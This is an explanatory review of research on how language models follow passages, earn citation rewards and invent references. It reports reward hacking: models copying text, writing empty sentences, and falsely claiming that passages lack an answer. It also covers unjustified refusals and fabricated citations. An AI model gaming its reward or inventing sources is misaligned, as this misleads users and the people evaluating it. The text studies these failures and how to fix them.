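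The comparison also favored CopyPasteLLM, which was trained on 241 questions of the same type. Context-DPO was trained on 18,000 samples from a different dataset, ConFiQA, and scored higher than CopyPasteLLM on that dataset. Results vary between papers. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports only 37.5% on FaithEval for Context-DPO with a Llama-3 model of the same size.

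Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce errors in its sources, and they recommend human oversight. But they developed it partly because people with rare diseases often consult language models without a doctor's help. These people are unlikely to notice a mistake in a medical passage, and a model trained to rely on its passages is less likely to point it out.

### CANOE: false passages in the reward

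Si and colleagues use false passages in reinforcement learning. Their method, CANOE, starts with facts from the database Wikidata, such as that the game character Super Mario comes from Japan. GPT-4o turns the facts into 10,000 passages and questions. Before it writes some of them, the researchers replace the answer with a similar but false one. If a passage stated that Super Mario comes from Italy, the model being trained would earn the reward for answering "Italy" and nothing for "Japan".

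The model writes a long answer and then a short one, and the total reward has three parts:

- 1 point if the short answer exactly matches the expected one.
- 1 point if the model can find the expected short answer when it receives its own long answer in place of the passage.
- 1 point for using the required format.

Si and colleagues added the second part because rewarding only short answers had taught models to copy bits of the passage and stop writing full answers. The second part prevents that but does not check the whole long answer. A long answer that gives the expected country could earn the point even if it also contains an invented detail.

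### The case for following the passage

Testing a model with false passages can show whether it answered from the passage or from memory. If a model reads that wood is buoyant and gives that answer, it could have ignored the passage. If it reads that wood is magnetic and gives that answer, the answer almost certainly came from the passage. FaithEval is therefore good evidence that a model relies on the passage, which ordinary support scores cannot measure.

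There are also many cases where the model should follow the passage. A hospital's record of a patient's allergies is better evidence than anything the model learned in training. If a shop changed its refund period from 30 days to 14 yesterday, customers need the new figure, and readers of medical guidance need the current version, not an older one from the training data. A model that always keeps to real-world facts is also of little use for fiction. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) describes models writing stories in which a false statement was supposed to be true. GPT-3.5 often only mentioned the statement without building the story on it, and another model tended to write about a single character who believed the statement in a world where it was false.

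Training models to follow passages also helps when the passages are accurate. In that case, CopyPasteLLM averaged 95.7% accuracy across three base models, compared with 90.3% before training.

As with outdated documents, a model that already knows more gains less by deferring to the passage. Suppose a model remembers science as well as GPT-4o, which was right 96.3% of the time without a passage. Suppose it follows false passages as often as CopyPasteLLM and always answers correctly when the passage is right. If a share q of the passages is false, the share of correct answers is at most (1 − q) + 0.072q. This is better than answering from memory only if q is below about 4%. For a private record, the model has no useful memory of its own, so following the record makes sense even if records contain errors fairly often.

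FaithEval's science questions are therefore a poor stand-in for questions about private records, because they test whether a model follows a passage that it has good reason to reject. A model that followed hospital records but rejected a passage claiming that wood is magnetic would be more useful than one that accepted both, but it would score lower on FaithEval.

### Abstaining and reporting conflicts

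FaithEval's two other parts do not reward following a false passage. In one, GPT-4o removed the answer from the passage, and the model being tested should reply "unknown". In the other, the documents contradict each other, and the model should reply "conflict". The prompt explains when to use these replies. The table gives results for three models from 2024.

| What the model receives | Reply marked as correct | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phi-3-medium |
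|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage supporting a false answer | the false answer | 47.5% | 73.9% | 60.8% |
| A passage without the answer | "unknown" | 59.7% | 62.1% | 7.4% |
| Documents that disagree | "conflict" | 93.2% | 94.4% | 4.0% |

Phi-3-medium followed false passages more often than GPT-4o did, but it almost never noticed missing or conflicting information. Following a passage is therefore a different skill from judging its contents.

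FaithEval also scores similar conflicts differently. If the passage about magnetic wood came with an ordinary physics text, "conflict" would be the right reply, and GPT-4o would probably give it. When the passage comes alone and conflicts only with what the model learned in training, FaithEval counts only the false answer as correct. Training on all three parts of FaithEval might make a model more careful, but CopyPasteLLM's training used only the false passages.

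Asking models to look for conflicts can make them less accurate on normal, consistent passages. When Ming and colleagues added that instruction to questions with such passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's fell from 85% to 83%.

A newer benchmark, PFaithBench, tests whether a model abstains at the right times. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models the same questions twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with the key information changed so that the passage no longer contained it. Most models answered too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, answered 32.6% of the questions it should have declined and declined 7.7% of those it should have answered. Olmo-3-7B declined too often, answering 12.2% of the questions it should have declined and declining 48.4% of those it should have answered.

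Training mostly shifted the balance between these errors. Models made up more answers when trained on more examples of answering, and declined too often when trained on more examples of declining.

PFaithBench counts a correct answer from memory as an error if the passage doesn't contain it, and calls this "leakage". That is reasonable when the user has asked for answers from the passage alone, but a model can then do well without judging whether a passage is true. To test that judgment, a benchmark would have to include both accurate and inaccurate passages and reward the true answer in each case. Ahmed and colleagues recommend a similar pairing of current and outdated documents.

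### Reporting a claim or asserting it

A model can also report what a passage states without presenting it as fact. Journalists do this with the phrase "according to", which gave Weller and colleagues the idea for their prompts. But their method puts the phrase in the prompt, so readers of the answer may never see it.

The table shows four possible answers to the tree branch question and their citation recall, assuming every sentence cites the false passage and the checker makes no mistakes.

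| Answer | Is it true? | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| The branch floats because wood is magnetic. | no | 100% |
| The branch floats because wood is buoyant. | yes | 0% |
| The document states that the branch floats because wood is magnetic. | yes, as a report | 100% |
| The document states that the branch floats because wood is magnetic. In fact, wood floats because it is less dense than water. | yes | 50% |

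The third answer is true and loses no points on a support score, but it can still mislead. If the model has information showing that the passage is wrong and the answer leaves this out, readers may take the answer as agreement with the passage. The fourth answer is more honest and more useful, but it loses half its score because nothing in the passage supports the correction. Training a model on citation recall would therefore teach it to leave the correction out.

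One solution is to score the two kinds of sentence separately, checking reports against the passage and the model's own statements against other evidence. This would need a source of truth outside the passage, and support scores were meant to avoid needing one. The model could also "correct" a passage that was right, for instance by giving the old refund period it had learned in training. Even then, the reader would see both figures and know they disagree.

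Starting every sentence with "the document states" would not help much, because readers would soon stop noticing it. Someone who asks what a contract provides already knows the answer comes from the contract. The phrase is most useful when someone asks about the world and the model has reason to doubt the only passage it has.

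## When supported sentences earn the reward, models copy

CopyPasteLLM copies because its developers trained it to. Models can also start copying when they are rewarded only for supported sentences, because a passage almost always supports a sentence taken from it word for word. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. The support score of one model they trained rose from 87% to 99%, while its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and contained far fewer of the expected facts.

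### Earlier signs in summaries and search engines

Automatic summaries can be extractive, consisting of sentences copied from the document, or abstractive, rephrasing it. *FEQA* (2020) describes extractive systems as largely faithful because they copy. Abstractive systems made more errors as their sentences moved further from the original wording.

A new system can therefore get a better faithfulness score just by copying more. *Faithful or Extractive* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) controls for this by plotting how faithful a summary should be at each level of copying, then comparing each system with the curve at its own level. Neither the paper's baseline nor several then-recent methods consistently beat this control, so the apparent gains of those methods may have come from copying. A program that picked the most faithful and least copied summary of each document did beat the control,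 which shows that copying was not the only way to improve.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found a similar pattern in AI search. Products with higher citation precision tended to give answers that people found less useful (a correlation of −0.96). Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest usefulness, and YouChat had the reverse. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its cited pages, including statements that had nothing to do with the question. A correlation across a few products can't prove that copying caused the low ratings, but irrelevant copied text is a likely reason.

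Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used ALCE's scores to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model gained 0.2 points for each expected fact in the answer, each sentence its citations supported and each citation that helped, and lost 0.2 for each failure. They noticed that its answers copied more from the sources after this training. When they rewarded only the citations, correctness fell on all three question sets, with the sharpest drop, from 17.5% to 12.6%, on questions whose answers are lists.

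Huang and colleagues also tested the model on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions they had not used in training. After reward training, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of claims that were factually correct barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%.

### Why copying raises the reward

The reward that Pham and colleagues studied, R, is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker accepts as supported, with a probability of at least 0.5. They sort sentences as follows:

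- Copied: at least half of the sentence's words lie in word-for-word matches of five or more words with the passages.
- Self-written: any other sentence.
- Empty: a self-written sentence that the checker accepts even when it receives only the question and no passages. In an answer about a song, "The song was released" is empty.

They call a self-written sentence grounded if it is not empty and the passages support it.

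Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a the share of self-written ones. The reward is the weighted average of the two:

R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences are supported more often than self-written ones, every extra copied sentence raises R. Among 131,087 sentences in RAGTruth, people labeled 12.2% of the self-written ones and 1.9% of the copied ones unsupported, so s_a is 0.878 and s_c is 0.981.

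- With 30% of sentences copied: R = 0.878 + 0.3 × 0.103 = 0.91
- With 80% of sentences copied: R = 0.878 + 0.8 × 0.103 = 0.96

The reward rises by five points, although the model's own sentences are exactly as unreliable as before.

The labels don't prove that rephrasing causes the errors, because models may copy simple facts and use their own words for harder tasks, such as combining two passages. The reward favors copying in either case. It also favors sentences that stay close to the source without copying it. Pham and colleagues divided self-written sentences, both grounded and unsupported, into thirds by similarity to the passages. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third.

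### How GRPO uses the reward

Pham and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, eight in this study.
2. Each answer receives its reward R.
3. A program turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer is than the rest of its group: A = (R − the group's mean) / (the group's standard deviation).
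4. Training makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes all of the answer's sentences more likely or all of them less likely. Suppose a group has only two answers. The first has two grounded sentences and a copied one, so R is 1. The second has two grounded sentences and an unsupported one, so R is 2/3. The advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two grounded sentences less likely. The second answer would have earned the full reward without its unsupported sentence, so the model can also raise its reward by writing less.

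Pham and colleagues checked how often this happens in real samples. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, the probability would rise for 75.5% of the grounded ones, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones, but for only 20.7% of the unsupported self-written ones. GRPO therefore discourages unsupported claims but hardly distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones.

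### What the trained models learned

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ALCE's ASQA questions. Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
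| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

After plain GRPO, 81% of the model's answers contained no self-written sentences. Llama-3.1-8B earned the reward in an even easier way, by writing generic statements. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8%, with an exact match of 0.5%. Copying is therefore one of several ways to exploit the reward, since any sentence the checker will not reject can earn it.

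The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, held copying near its original level. But refusals more than doubled, and answers became shorter and emptier. A stronger penalty would not remove the incentive. If β is the penalty's weight, the ideal trained model would give each answer a probability proportional to

(the starting model's probability) × exp(R / β)

A higher R helps an answer at every value of β, however the answer earned it. Raising β weakens both the incentive to copy and the incentive to write grounded sentences.

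The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copy share from the reward. Pham and colleagues set the multiple to the difference between s_c and s_a in each model's own samples, so that copying would no longer increase the reward. Qwen3.5-9B mostly stopped copying, but it declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Its reward was still 92%, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals.

Across all models and datasets, 47.2% of refusals under the copy penalty were unjustified, because the passages answered the question at least in part. One refusal read, "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." When the passages do contain the answer, such a sentence is false, but a model can still earn the full reward for it.

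DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also increased copying. Pham and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only pairs in which both answers copied about the same amount, but the copy share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives each sentence its own credit. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

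- It is not copied.
- It is not empty.
- The passages support it.

The credit for a sentence that passes depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

This is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.58 at p = 0.75, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1, so sentences that the checker accepts with more confidence earn more. A sentence that fails any test earns nothing.

ASC then calculates each sentence's advantage by comparing it with all the sentences in the group, rather than comparing whole answers. The table applies both methods to the two answers described above, assuming the grounded sentences earn full credit.

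| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Two grounded sentences in the first answer | +1 each | +0.7 each |
| Copied sentence in the first answer | +1 | −1.4 |
| Two grounded sentences in the second answer | −1 each | +0.7 each |
| Unsupported sentence in the second answer | −1 | −1.4 |

ASC makes all four grounded sentences more likely and the copied and unsupported ones less likely. Pham and colleagues prove more generally that a sentence that fails a test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit.

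### Fewer errors and more self-written sentences

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which they had not used in training. They compared ASC with three alternatives: GRPO plus a KL penalty, the copy penalty, and a "sentence reward" that scores sentences separately but leaves out the tests for copying and emptiness. Gemma-4-31B, a different model from the training checker, judged the self-written sentences. The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B.

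| Training | Self-written sentences that are unsupported | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty had the lowest error rate because the model declined to answer four in five questions. ASC was the only method that both lowered the error rate and increased the number of supported self-written sentences in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The median changes were a 38% drop in the error rate and a 46% rise in supported sentences.

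The count of remaining errors depends heavily on the judge. Pham and colleagues counted a sentence as an error only when Gemma rated it almost certainly unsupported. On ELI5, Gemma flagged 6.0% of the original Qwen3.5-9B's self-written sentences, and 3.4% after ASC. A second checker, not used in training, flagged 29.1% before ASC and 21.2% after.

Human annotators also found an improvement. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they judged one self-written sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC version's, a drop of about a quarter, compared with more than a third in Gemma's figures for the same model and dataset.

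The annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers. They preferred ASC's answer in 22 pairs and the original model's in 12, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The other 41 pairs had no winner. Two judge models rated ASC's answers about as good as the original model's. They preferred ASC's answers to those of the other three methods, but only narrowly to the sentence reward's.

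An ordinary support score would have ranked the methods differently. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the score was 92.7% for GRPO with a KL penalty, 92.2% for the sentence reward, 90.6% for ASC and 90.2% for the copy penalty. A developer choosing by that score would have picked GRPO with a KL penalty, which made one model decline 44% of the questions.

### Which parts of ASC matter

Pham and colleagues removed or replaced one part of ASC at a time on Qwen3.5-9B:

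- Without the copy test, the average copy share rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, higher than in the original model.
- Without the emptiness test, the share of empty sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on ExpertQA doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%.
- With GRPO's whole-answer advantage, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences, but the error rate rose on four of the five datasets.
- With the same credit for every supported sentence, however confident the checker was, the error rate rose on all five.

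Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Three runs of ASC on Qwen3.5-4B had error rates of 6.5%, 8.6% and 7.9% on ExpertQA, versus 8.7% for the original model. The evidence is strongest for the copy test, because without it, copying increased on every dataset.

### What ASC can miss

The copy test detects only matching strings of words. Changing every fifth word of a copied sentence breaks all the five-word matches, so the sentence would count as self-written. The trained models do not seem to have exploited this, since they wrote fewer close paraphrases than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit it, as the study trained each model for only 922 steps and tested none with more than 9 billion parameters.

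ASC also makes models less likely to decline when they should. The original models were usually right to decline, since the passages did not answer 85.4% of the questions they declined. After ASC, the models answered most of those questions. Where the original models had rightly declined, ASC's answers won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a reward for justified refusals.

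Giving no credit for copying also works poorly for tasks that need the exact words, such as quoting a law. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary support reward already works for these tasks.

ASC improves support but does not test whether the passages are true. If a model receives FaithEval's passage about magnetic wood and explains in its own words that a branch floats because wood is magnetic, the sentence passes all three tests. On ASQA, where the expected answers are known, the four models wrote more sentences that the passages supported, but each model's score for giving the expected answers (exact match) changed by less than one percentage point.

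### Citation rewards for research agents

Developers of deep research agents usually combine citation scores with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer that a judge model scores one by one. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open 8-billion-parameter research agent this way. Its citation reward is

0.6 × (average F1 of the claims) + 0.4 × (share of cited snippets that exist)

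For each claim with a citation, the judge scores recall as 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and precision as 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if not. When the cited text is relevant, a fully supported claim has an F1 of 1, a partly supported one 0.67 and an unsupported one 0, so a claim copied from its source gets full marks.

Shao and colleagues give an example of reward hacking in which a model copies text word for word to raise its citation precision. To counter reward hacking, they change the rubric during training. After the agent has written eight answers to a question, another model compares them and adds criteria, including negative ones for faults it finds. The program keeps up to five of these added criteria per question, those on which the answers' scores differ most.

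The defense was demonstrated on a fault other than copying. A model asked for a survey of research sometimes responded with Python code, and did so less often once a negative criterion penalized it. Copying could be harder to stop, because the program deletes any added criterion on which all eight answers score the same, and would therefore delete a rule against copying if all eight copied equally. The defense should work best early, while some answers still copy less than others.

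During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and its recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. Copying also raises these scores, so they do not show how much of the gain came from better writing. Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off after 650 of the 4,000 steps because it had stopped helping and slowed training, then turned it on again for the last 650 steps because citation quality had dropped. In a separate 650-step comparison, the agent's average benchmark score was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it.

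*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses a similar setup with fixed rubrics. The rubric makes up 70% of the reward, and citations, format and searching make up 10% each. Citation F1 accounts for at most 6% of the total, so an agent gains little by copying to raise it. But because the rubrics are fixed, no rule against copying can be added if the agent starts copying for other reasons.

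*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a lenient test of citation precision. Its judge counts a snippet as relevant if some of the statement's key points are "supported by or extracted from" it. A copied statement passes easily, but so can one that combines a supported point with an invented one, and the invented point then has to be caught by the separate recall test.

Models can also exploit gaps in rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat the original when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without one. The rubric mostly listed things to include, so the model could satisfy it while becoming less precise, relevant and concise. A better checker would not have helped, because the rubric did not cover these faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix such gaps before training. It also describes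 another group's method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so the list varies during training.

Some developers reward a certain amount of copying. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) gives a model credit when its reasoning repeats word sequences from the key evidence, and subtracts credit when it repeats irrelevant text. Without the subtraction, copying everything would also earn a high reward. The method needs a dataset that marks the key evidence. ASC, in contrast, gives no credit for copying, even from the right passage, but it applies only to answers and not to the reasoning before them.

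Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, connect the citation reward to the correct answer. They train search agents on questions that take several steps to solve, and split each question into single facts. A fact counts only if the agent names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts link it to the final answer. The total reward is

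0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of facts that count, relative to the best answer in the group)

Here "correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent cites its sources. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the citation part of the reward to wrong answers, a 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a difficult web search test, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, below its 14.1% before reinforcement learning.

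The requirement that facts link to the answer also mattered. Suppose a question asks for a film whose director was born in Lisbon and whose composer won a certain prize. Without that requirement, an agent could earn credit by naming any director from Lisbon and citing a biography. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check, agents learned shortcuts like this, and accuracy on BrowseComp fell to 15.1%. The researchers also count at most 20 cited pages per answer, so that agents cannot raise their reward by citing more.

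This method needs questions with known answers, which most real research requests do not have. But the training seems to carry over to open-ended reports. A 30-billion-parameter agent trained with the full reward scored 42.0 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 39.3 for one rewarded only for correct answers. That score measures qualities such as comprehensiveness and readability, but not whether the reports are true.

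## Invented references: the look of a source without the source

Copying requires a source, but a model can also write a reference with authors, a title, a journal and a year for a work that does not exist. Such a reference cannot be given a support score because there is no text to compare with the claim. Readers may be unable to tell it from a real one unless they look it up.

### How often models invent references

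Research on this problem began in 2023, when Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and searched for all 636 works it cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). The invented references often combined real authors with made-up titles.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) gave the same prompts to newer models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references, though some models still do.

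*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports much higher rates for models without web search. Depending on the model, 10.2% to 98.4% of responses contained an invented reference. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail checked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time, so roughly 20% of the references it gave were invented. Part of the gap between the two studies may be due to their different tasks, since a literature review lets a model choose the works it remembers best.

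Progress also seems uneven across products. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that free and cheap models are probably not improving in legal contexts.

Models with web search can still invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from ten systems. They counted a link as invented if it failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The rate ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have existed. The systems are also old, and newer ones may do better. Almost none of GPT-5.4's links failed in the PricewaterhouseCoopers test.

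*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references. The librarian Aaron Tay attributes almost all such references to general-purpose chatbots that do not look anything up. Tay also cites a survey in which 41.5% of 97 researchers copied formatted references without checking them.

### A retracted commentary and a withdrawn report

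In September 2025, the journal *PNAS* published a commentary on the aging brain by two researchers in Israel. They had used Microsoft's Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a medical database, into formatted references, and had not checked the result. Most of the references do not appear in public databases. The journal retracted the commentary in July 2026, citing both the references and an AI-generated figure that broke its rules. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes the case based on the journal's retraction notice. The researchers had apparently started from identifiers of real papers, so an ordinary database lookup would have returned the correct details.

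The accounting firm KPMG published a report on AI agents in October 2025. GPTZero, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five accurately pointed to real sources. According to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI*, another 28 had altered titles or made-up details for a real source, and the remaining 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

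The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organizations said that claims in KPMG's AI report about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation (The Next Web, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The *Financial Times* verified GPTZero's findings (Engadget, *A report on the benefits of AI*), but how much KPMG relied on AI is still unconfirmed (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1563*, 2026).

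### Inability and incentive

One explanation for invented references is that the model does not remember the right reference and writes the most plausible substitute. *GhostCite* (2026) found patterns that fit this explanation. The share of references that were invented rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025, a year for which the models had little or no training data. When the researchers repeated a request, real references reappeared more consistently than invented ones, and the most frequent references were famous papers.

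*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, offers a reason beyond inability why a model gives a reference instead of admitting that it has none. It argues that common training and test methods reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a model that has a 5% chance of recalling the right reference.

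| Scoring rule | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, 0 if wrong | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 point if right, −1 if wrong | −0.90 | 0 |
| 1 point for any reference that looks real | 1 | 0 |

Under the last rule, an invented reference gets the same reward as a real one. If training works like this, invented references are a form of reward hacking, and better memory alone might not eliminate them.

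### Obscure and impossible questions

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations. The study was preregistered, meaning that Naboulsi recorded its predictions and methods publicly before collecting the data. It used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Each field had 100 questions of each of these kinds:

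- Well known: the right reference exists and many other works cite it.
- Obscure: the right reference exists, but fewer than 50 works cite it.
- Impossible: no right reference exists. Naboulsi searched several databases to make sure that nothing similar did.

A model is unlikely to remember the right reference for an obscure question, and an impossible question has no right reference. Naboulsi reasoned that models should behave similarly on both if they invent references only because they can't recall real ones. If they invent references because training rewards it, their behavior should differ, because an honest answer looks different in each case. Naboulsi predicted that training would increase fabrication most on obscure questions, where the incentive to fabricate should be strongest.

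The main test used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from three base models with publicly available weights: two Llama 3.1 models and OLMo 2. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, first by having it imitate example answers, then through DPO and a final stage that usually involves reinforcement learning. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented reference, so an answer without references counted as not fabricated.

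On obscure questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after all post-training. The paper's abstract describes this rise as "across the board", but the figures apply only to obscure questions. Part of the rise occurred because base models seldom cite anything. The OLMo base model gave references in 5.3% of its answers and the final version in 76.3%, so the low figure for base models does not mean that they were more careful.

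### Asking for citations

Naboulsi also gave the same checkpoints different instructions. The table compares results when the prompt was only the question with results when it also requested at least two academic citations, first for the original 12 checkpoints and then with three more added.

| Checkpoints | Fabricated answers: question alone | Fabricated answers: asked for citations | Change in points |
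|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| 9 post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| 4 base | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| 11 post-trained | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

Asking for citations changed the fabrication rate by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base models, or by 41.5 points when the added checkpoints are included. The smaller figure is due to the Qwen2.5-72B base model, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi could not explain why it behaved like a post-trained model.

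Longer answers have more room for references, so Naboulsi also asked for at least three detailed paragraphs without mentioning citations. The post-trained models fabricated references 28.4 points less often under this instruction than when asked for citations, so length alone does not explain the result.

The number of references per answer explains more of the gap between base and post-trained models. If each reference has an independent 40% chance of being invented, an answer with one reference has a 40% chance of counting as fabricated, and an answer with two has a 64% chance. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of references, the gap shrank considerably but did not disappear.

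The study included no commercial models, but a small test suggests that they behave similarly. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid references.

### A reward that counts references

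To test whether a careless reward could favor this behavior, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features of an answer: the number of references, their format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the journals looked. The model had no information about whether the works existed. It ranked answers from the final version of OLMo above answers from the base model 86% of the time.

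The preference came almost entirely from the number of references. Among 904 pairs with equal numbers of references, the rate was 51.6%, close to chance, and nearly all were ties. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for citing more would favor the post-trained model, but it gives little reason to think that a reward for convincing details would. It also does not show that any developer used such a reward.

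### The prediction that failed

Post-training did not raise fabrication significantly more on obscure questions than on well-known ones. With 12 checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. After this result, Naboulsi added three of the 23 checkpoints originally planned, under a rule fixed before collecting the new data. That raised the chance to 83%, and the estimate was then slightly in the opposite direction.

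This result is evidence against the idea that models learn to invent references selectively, where the incentive to guess is strongest. It is weaker evidence against the simpler idea that models are rewarded for every reference that looks real, because that reward would encourage fabrication on all kinds of questions.

A positive result would not have been decisive either, because inability could also make models behave differently on obscure and impossible questions. Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about made-up things but hallucinated more about obscure real ones. As The Decoder reports, they suspect that a model has seen fragments of information about the obscure ones, enough to trigger an answer but not a correct one.

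Instruction-following could explain the effect of asking for citations. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model that tries to supply two references it doesn't have will invent them, even if training never rewarded invention. The models also gave references less often when the prompt told them to prefer uncertainty to a wrong citation, in 31.9% of answers compared with 67.7% for the question alone.

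The timing also counts against the reward explanation, because most of the rise had occurred by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The models may have learned from these examples that a good answer contains references.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that settling the question would require changing the reward during training. Researchers could train three copies of one checkpoint on the same questions, rewarding the first for every reference, the second only for references that exist, and not rewarding the third for references at all. If the first copy then invented far more references than the third, the reward would be the cause. If all three invented references about equally often when asked for citations, instruction-following or the earlier examples would be a better explanation.

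### Signs of invention inside a model

An invented reference is dishonest only if the model internally represents it as invented or otherwise misleads readers about its grounds. Naboulsi looked for such a representation in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, a post-trained Llama model, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values.

A probe trained on true and false general statements could not distinguish real references from invented ones, but one trained on references could. Given one real and one invented reference from new questions, the second probe would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. Question difficulty did not explain its success, as far as Naboulsi could measure it.

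The model's internal values therefore differ between real and invented references, but the difference could reflect something like familiarity with a title. Naboulsi does not claim that the model knows which references are fake or intends to deceive anyone. A developer might still be able to use the difference as a warning that a reference may be invented.

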